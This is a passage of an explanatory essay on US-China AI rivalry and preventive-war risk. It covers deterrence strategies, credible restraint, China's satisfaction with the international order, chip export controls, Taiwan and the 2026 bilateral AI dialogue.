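Persuading governments to take AI seriously could make war more likely because, as Clark observes, a leader who comes to believe in transformative AGI also has a reason to attack. A government that dismisses the technology as science fiction is less likely to start a preventive war, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it is also likely to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes control. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he admits that the American government has little influence over such claims compared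 with companies that want to encourage investment.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller groups the ways of averting an attack by how they change a potential attacker's calculation.

| Approach | How it discourages an attack | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Makes the attack likely to fail | Costs come first, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected |
| Punishment | Makes the attack too costly | The threat must be believable, and the victim must know who attacked |
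| Reassurance | Makes peace more attractive than attack | Rivals distrust promises, and intentions can change |

Denial includes active defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity that lets work continue elsewhere. It requires no threat or promise, because the attacker can see much of it beforehand. However, it deters only if a failed attack would leave the attacker worse off. A missile strike is expensive, so even a moderate chance of failure may discourage one. Some attacks on AI programmes are so cheap that a government might try them repeatedly, even if each had little chance of success.

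Deterrence by punishment suits a country such as the United States, which already pays for forces that can threaten severe retaliation. It should work well against a large strike, because American sensors would identify the attacker and a few low-casualty attacks could not cripple an industry as large as American AI. It works less well against a small or ambiguous attack, for which a nuclear response would be out of proportion. A government could announce exactly what would trigger retaliation, but its rival might then attack just below that threshold. Covert attacks are the hardest to punish, although an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage. Mueller therefore expects major war to remain the easiest thing to deter, but warns that a small attack can grow into one.

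Reassurance matters most when a rival expects to lose gradually if it stays at peace. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 despite poor prospects because they thought their position without war would be worse. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI could plausibly feel the same. To reassure them, the United States might offer joint development, an exchange of technology or more openness about its work. Benefits that continue only while both sides keep the agreement tend to work better than a one-time benefit, because they give each side something to lose by breaking it.

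A government can't fully pursue defence, reassurance and the threat of punishment at the same time. For example, it can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed enough to reassure a rival that it could stop them. Sharing technology may calm a rival but may also improve its ability to attack, and a force that can carry out a punishment can also start a war. But Mueller finds quite a few measures that help one approach without doing much to undermine the others. They include better ways of tracing attacks, many kinds of spare capacity, and reassurances that don't leave a country exposed.

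### Whether the leader can promise restraint

Patell and Guest examine the most ambitious form of reassurance, a credible American promise not to threaten another country's survival even if AI made that easy. They call the feared action "trampling". They present restraint as being in America's own interest because it would make a preventive war less likely, and such a war would probably badly harm the United States even if it won. They point out that the United States sometimes shaped its Cold War nuclear forces for stability even when this gave up some ability to win a nuclear war.

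A public promise restrains a government because breaking it would bring a penalty, such as a damaged reputation. Suppose the United States promised not to trample China, and the penalty for breaking that promise were 10. That would restrain a government that expected to gain 5 from trampling China, but not one that expected to gain 50. The second government could make the same promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. AI makes it worse, because a fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times over. American voters may also not care about a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed their cooperation.

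The "type-shift" problem is that leaders' intentions can change. Even if China completely trusted the current president's promise, a successor would eventually take office, and the prospect of overwhelming power might change either president's intentions. If each president had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the promise, the chance that three in a row would keep it would be only 51 per cent.

Some measures would make trampling difficult to carry out instead of only deterring it. Patell and Guest call these "foreclosure guarantees". The nearer-term options they examine include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern AI models' behaviour, using hardware to avoid certain capabilities, and changing the rules on personnel, internal use and war powers. They class escrow arrangements and systems whose capabilities degrade automatically as more speculative.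 They think credible restraint would be hard if the United States were certain to be the only country to gain the new capabilities, though layers of policy combined with technical breakthroughs might achieve it.

The United States may not need China's complete trust to prevent an attack. Suppose Chinese leaders would attack only if they thought the risk of being overpowered was above 20 per cent. If they see a 60 per cent chance that America will gain enough of an advantage to overpower China, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then do so, the risk is 30 per cent. Measures that reduced the 50 per cent figure to 30 per cent would lower the risk to 18 per cent, which is below the threshold, even though Chinese leaders would still have many doubts about American intentions.

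A useful promise from Washington would have to cover what American companies could do for the government, because companies, not the government, are building the most advanced systems. Patell and Guest argue that the government could buy the technology or become more closely involved with the companies, and that China might assume close ties even where they were weak. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

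A near-tie makes it easier for the United States and China to promise restraint, because neither can yet overpower the other and each could punish a breach with forces and AI systems of similar quality. Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He does not expect such pledges to remove distrust, and would combine them with better intelligence, continued American investment and a large effort to protect society from AI-enabled attacks.

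### Surviving the race without winning it

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) give protection priority over promises. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to keep later choices open, rather than to win the race or slow it. They took the idea from developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

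For data centres, this means spreading work over several protected sites so that no single one is essential. Clark quotes the same advice from Burdette and Demelash, who note that it matters most if AGI requires enormous amounts of computing. Companies may resist because they would pay for the duplication and lose some efficiency. Governments will also be more reluctant to accept the delay the more importance they place on being first.

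MAIM works only if a rival can still disable a dangerous AI project, whereas Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" seeks to make attacks on AI fail. Mueller argues that protective measures usually threaten nobody, which is true of a backup generator for a hospital or defences for a city's power grid. Protecting an American data centre may seem more threatening to China if China fears the model inside it. In a lasting near-tie, both countries could protect their programmes, and neither would lose much from the other's protection. If one country were pulling ahead, protection would shield its bid for dominance, and the other might want to attack before that protection was in place.

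## Whether China is a dissatisfied challenger, and what chips and Taiwan add

Chinese leaders' response to a better-protected American AI industry would depend partly on what they want from the international order. Power-transition theorists fear parity only with a dissatisfied challenger, and scholars have argued for more than twenty years about whether China is one. Chips and Taiwan make the answer matter less, because a dispute over either could lead to war even if China accepted most of the existing rules.

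### Four measures that disagree

One measure of satisfaction compares a state's allies with those of the dominant state, on the assumption that states with similar allies want similar things. It is of little use for China, which has one formal defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has about 50 allies. A common version, known as S, runs from −1 for opposite alliance patterns to 1 for identical ones. If we count alliances only as present or absent across 190 other countries, and assume the two share no allies, China scores 0.46 with the United States. Switzerland, which has no allies, scores 0.47, so S barely distinguishes a rival from a neutral country.

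Lemke and Werner used military build-ups to measure dissatisfaction, and by that measure the evidence on China is mixed. China's military spending has risen every year for about three decades, which suggests dissatisfaction. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put spending at 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2024, half the American share, so most of the rise came from economic growth. China's nuclear build-up is harder to explain by growth, since its arsenal roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, to about 600 warheads. Even so, a government satisfied with the existing order might want more warheads if it feared American missile defences.

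Votes in the United Nations General Assembly show how far a state disagrees with American policy, which is not the same as rejecting the rules. China votes against the United States most of the time, but so do many other countries. In 2024, 187 countries voted to condemn the American embargo on Cuba, and only the United States and Israel voted against.

In his 2003 article *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether China joined international bodies, kept their rules, tried to rewrite them once inside, and wanted a radical redistribution of power. He found that China had joined at least as many organisations as expected for its level of development, and he found little evidence that it was clearly revisionist. But Organski expected a dissatisfied challenger to put up with the rules while it was weak, so China's good behaviour in 2003 does not show whether it was satisfied.

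### What China wants to change

China is much stronger now, and its record is more mixed. In 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and in a joint statement with Russia in February 2022 it opposed NATO enlargement. Yet He and colleagues describe China as defending many international institutions while trying, with only partial success, to build new ones. They would count a Chinese-led International Monetary Fund that lent money without conditions as a transformation of the order, but not a change in the Fund's voting shares. China has about 6 per cent of the Fund's votes and about 17 per cent of the world economy, so it has an obvious reason to want at least a larger voting share.

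Johnston returned to the question in 2019 and argued that China faces separate sets of rules for sovereignty, trade, finance, human rights and other areas, rather than a single order it can accept or reject. China strongly supports the rules on sovereignty, which protect it from outside interference, and opposes much of what Western governments promote on political rights. This account is more accurate than calling China satisfied or dissatisfied, but harder to use in a theory that depends on a single answer.

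The best-known opposing assessment is Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021), which uses Communist Party documents to argue that China has followed a strategy to displace the United States, first by blunting American power in Asia, then by building its own influence there, and since about 2016 by expanding that effort worldwide. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan used 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of speeches by President Xi Jinping to argue nearly the opposite. They describe a status quo power preoccupied with stability at home, whose aims abroad are limited and mostly concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade.

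Both sides rely on what Chinese officials say and write, but officials may hide their aims or may not have decided on them. Aims can also grow with power, so a government that wants little while it is six months behind in AI might want more if it were six months ahead.

The disagreement also matters less for the risk of war than it seems, because Kang and colleagues include Taiwan among China's highest priorities. On their account, China could be satisfied with nearly all international rules and still be willing to fight over Taiwan.

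### When the leading state changes the rules

Power-transition theorists usually look for dissatisfaction only in the challenger, but Steve Chan argues in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) that the dominant state can be the revisionist.

He can point to plenty of recent American conduct. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. It has left the World Health Organization and raised tariffs far above the levels it once negotiated. American officials reply that China broke the spirit of the trade rules first, through subsidies and pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. That reply has some merit, but it is still an argument for changing the rules.

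If the United States is revising the order, China could become dissatisfied without changing its own aims. A China that had accepted the trade rules of 2001 might object to the rules of 2026 because they are worse for China. Satisfaction would then depend on the leader's actions as well as the challenger's ambitions, and a researcher who measured it only from Chinese behaviour would mistake a reaction to the new rules for a change in China's aims.

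A revisionist leading state also fits Copeland's and Levy's accounts of decline better than it fits Organski's. He and his colleagues describe the United States as using increasingly strong economic and military strategies to thwart China's rise. They also think Trump's policies, though meant to restore American dominance, may speed up the country's decline.

In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel argues that the United States should seek decisive technical superiority over China. He thinks even near-equal capabilities would be hazardous, because China is so uncooperative that the two countries would compete to lower standards in areas such as autonomous weapons and genetic engineering. This argument for preponderance depends on China refusing to cooperate, but not on China wanting a war.

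### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In a near-tie, a dissatisfied China would be less dangerous if it cared little about superintelligence than if it expected superintelligence to decide the future. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not, at least in public, talk as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

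On this account, some of those actors believe the story and others may be inflating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and benefit from policies meant to outpace China. Rendall and colleagues compare them with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats for their own ends. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. No comparable Chinese programme is publicly known.

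China's official plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for adoption of new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably have put more emphasis on building it.

But some Chinese leaders are interested in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also describes AGI as his company's aim. Executives have customers and investors to impress, so their speeches are weak evidence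 of state policy, but they are better evidence that the idea is now familiar to the people who build Chinese AI.

It is also hard to tell whether China doesn't want to race or can't. With about a tenth of America's computing power, it might concentrate on adopting AI even if its leaders would prefer to build superintelligence first. Clearer signs that China is racing would be an order to pool companies' chips for research, or a decision to stop publishing the best models.

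The assessments by Ó hÉigeartaigh and by Rendall and colleagues may therefore be correct now but no longer hold next year. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted. They add that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips.

### Chip controls and the comparison with Japan

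The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions have varied. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States now allows some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

The United States tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises the Commerce Department's new rule, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they can't buy. Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is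 about 760 H200 chips, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train a leading model.

The rule counts linked data centres together and covers access through intermediaries. It can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally ends a Biden-era rule on chip exports that the government had already said it would not enforce. The department will review data-centre applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so the rule is not a complete ban.

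Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) suggests why such controls might lead to war even if no one attacks a laboratory. Trade makes a country richer but vulnerable to being cut off. Copeland argues that leaders whose countries depend on trade stay peaceful while they expect it to continue, but find force more attractive if they expect to lose it, because they foresee decline.

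Suppose access to American chips would be worth 20 to China, and losing them after coming to rely on them would leave it 10 worse off. If Chinese leaders see an 80 per cent chance of keeping access, the trade is worth 14 on average. At 20 per cent, it is worth −4. Present trade can be the same in both cases, so an announcement that closes off future supplies could matter more than the number of chips it stops this year.

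Japan in 1941 is one of Copeland's main cases. That July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and the freeze soon amounted to an oil embargo. The table compares Japan's position with China's.

| | Japan in 1941 | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it lost | About 80 per cent of its oil supply | Most of the best AI chips, a small part of its imports |
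| How quickly the loss would hurt | Fuel stocks would last perhaps two years | Existing chips keep working, but AI may fall further behind |
| Whether conquest could replace it | Yes, with oil from the Dutch East Indies | Probably not, since Taiwan's factories need foreign machines and software |
| What it could withhold in return | Very little | Critical minerals |
| Expected future supply | None without withdrawing from conquered territory | Uncertain, as Washington both tightens and loosens controls |

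The comparison is weak at present because China's armed forces can operate without the latest AI chips, whereas Japan's could not operate without oil. China can also retaliate short of war. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, and that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November.

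The comparison with Japan would be stronger if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would soon be the main source of national power, because advanced chips would then matter to them much as oil did to Japan. A fast takeoff would also strengthen it, by turning a slow disadvantage into an urgent one. How dangerous the controls are therefore depends partly on whether China is racing. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories can manage with older chips, but one that expects superintelligence may see the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently weak.

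The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. If it succeeds, Washington will have less power to harm it, which removes Copeland's motive for war. But China will also have less to lose by fighting.

### What Taiwan adds

China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. Taiwan now makes most of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to escalate to war.

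Seizing the factories is probably the weakest motive. Fighting could wreck them, their engineers might leave, and foreign suppliers would stop servicing the machines. Cutting the United States off from them is a more plausible motive. American export controls reduce what China would lose by doing this, because it already can't buy most of the best Taiwanese AI chips. China would still lose a great deal, since it buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan. In 2024 it spent about $385 billion on imported chips of all kinds, more than it spent on imported crude oil.

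Even a completely successful blockade would change the AI balance slowly. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and adds nine a year, all with Taiwanese chips, while China has one unit and adds half a unit a year from its own factories. After two years of peace, the United States would have 27 units to China's two, or 13.5 times as much. If a blockade stopped all American additions for those two years, the United States would have nine units to China's two, or 4.5 times as much.

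American data centres would keep working during a blockade of Taiwan. In a takeoff driven by better software, the United States could complete it with the chips it already had, so a blockade would come too late. China would therefore be more tempted to use Taiwan against American AI if takeoff were slow or depended on ever more chips. The case for preventive attack on AI laboratories, by contrast, is strongest in a fast takeoff.

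Taiwan's chips also give the United States a stronger reason to defend the island, which should help deter China. This deterrent may weaken as TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, expands its factories in Arizona. A US president who could get enough chips at home might be less willing to risk a nuclear war over Taiwan, and Chinese leaders who expected this would have a reason to wait. Taiwanese leaders might also expect this and seek firmer American guarantees now, which Beijing would regard as a provocation.

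### The 2026 dialogue

Trump and Xi have tried to keep these disputes from getting worse. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The Chinese text did not adopt that wording, however, so the American title is not evidence that China has made superintelligence a goal.

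The incident channel could be useful in a crisis. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Without a warning, that country might take the break-in for a deliberate attack. Triolo says each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

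Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the talks can go much further. He thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Balance-of-power theorists tend to overlook this drawback of a near-tie. The hope of winning may discourage a desperate attack, but it also makes both sides less willing to accept limits.

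The next meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule was due to take effect. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the visit to advance the dialogue, including ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

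The promise is broader than the one Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since an officer who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not exercise much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

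The leaders mostly restated their positions on Taiwan and chips, the two disputes most likely to cause a war. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* reports that Xi urged the United States to do the right thing on Taiwan, and that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. It also reports Chinese opposition to the chip rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, and that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

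Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has two years left in office. Chinese officials deciding how far to rely on American chips, or how long to wait for Taiwan, have to plan for an unknown successor.
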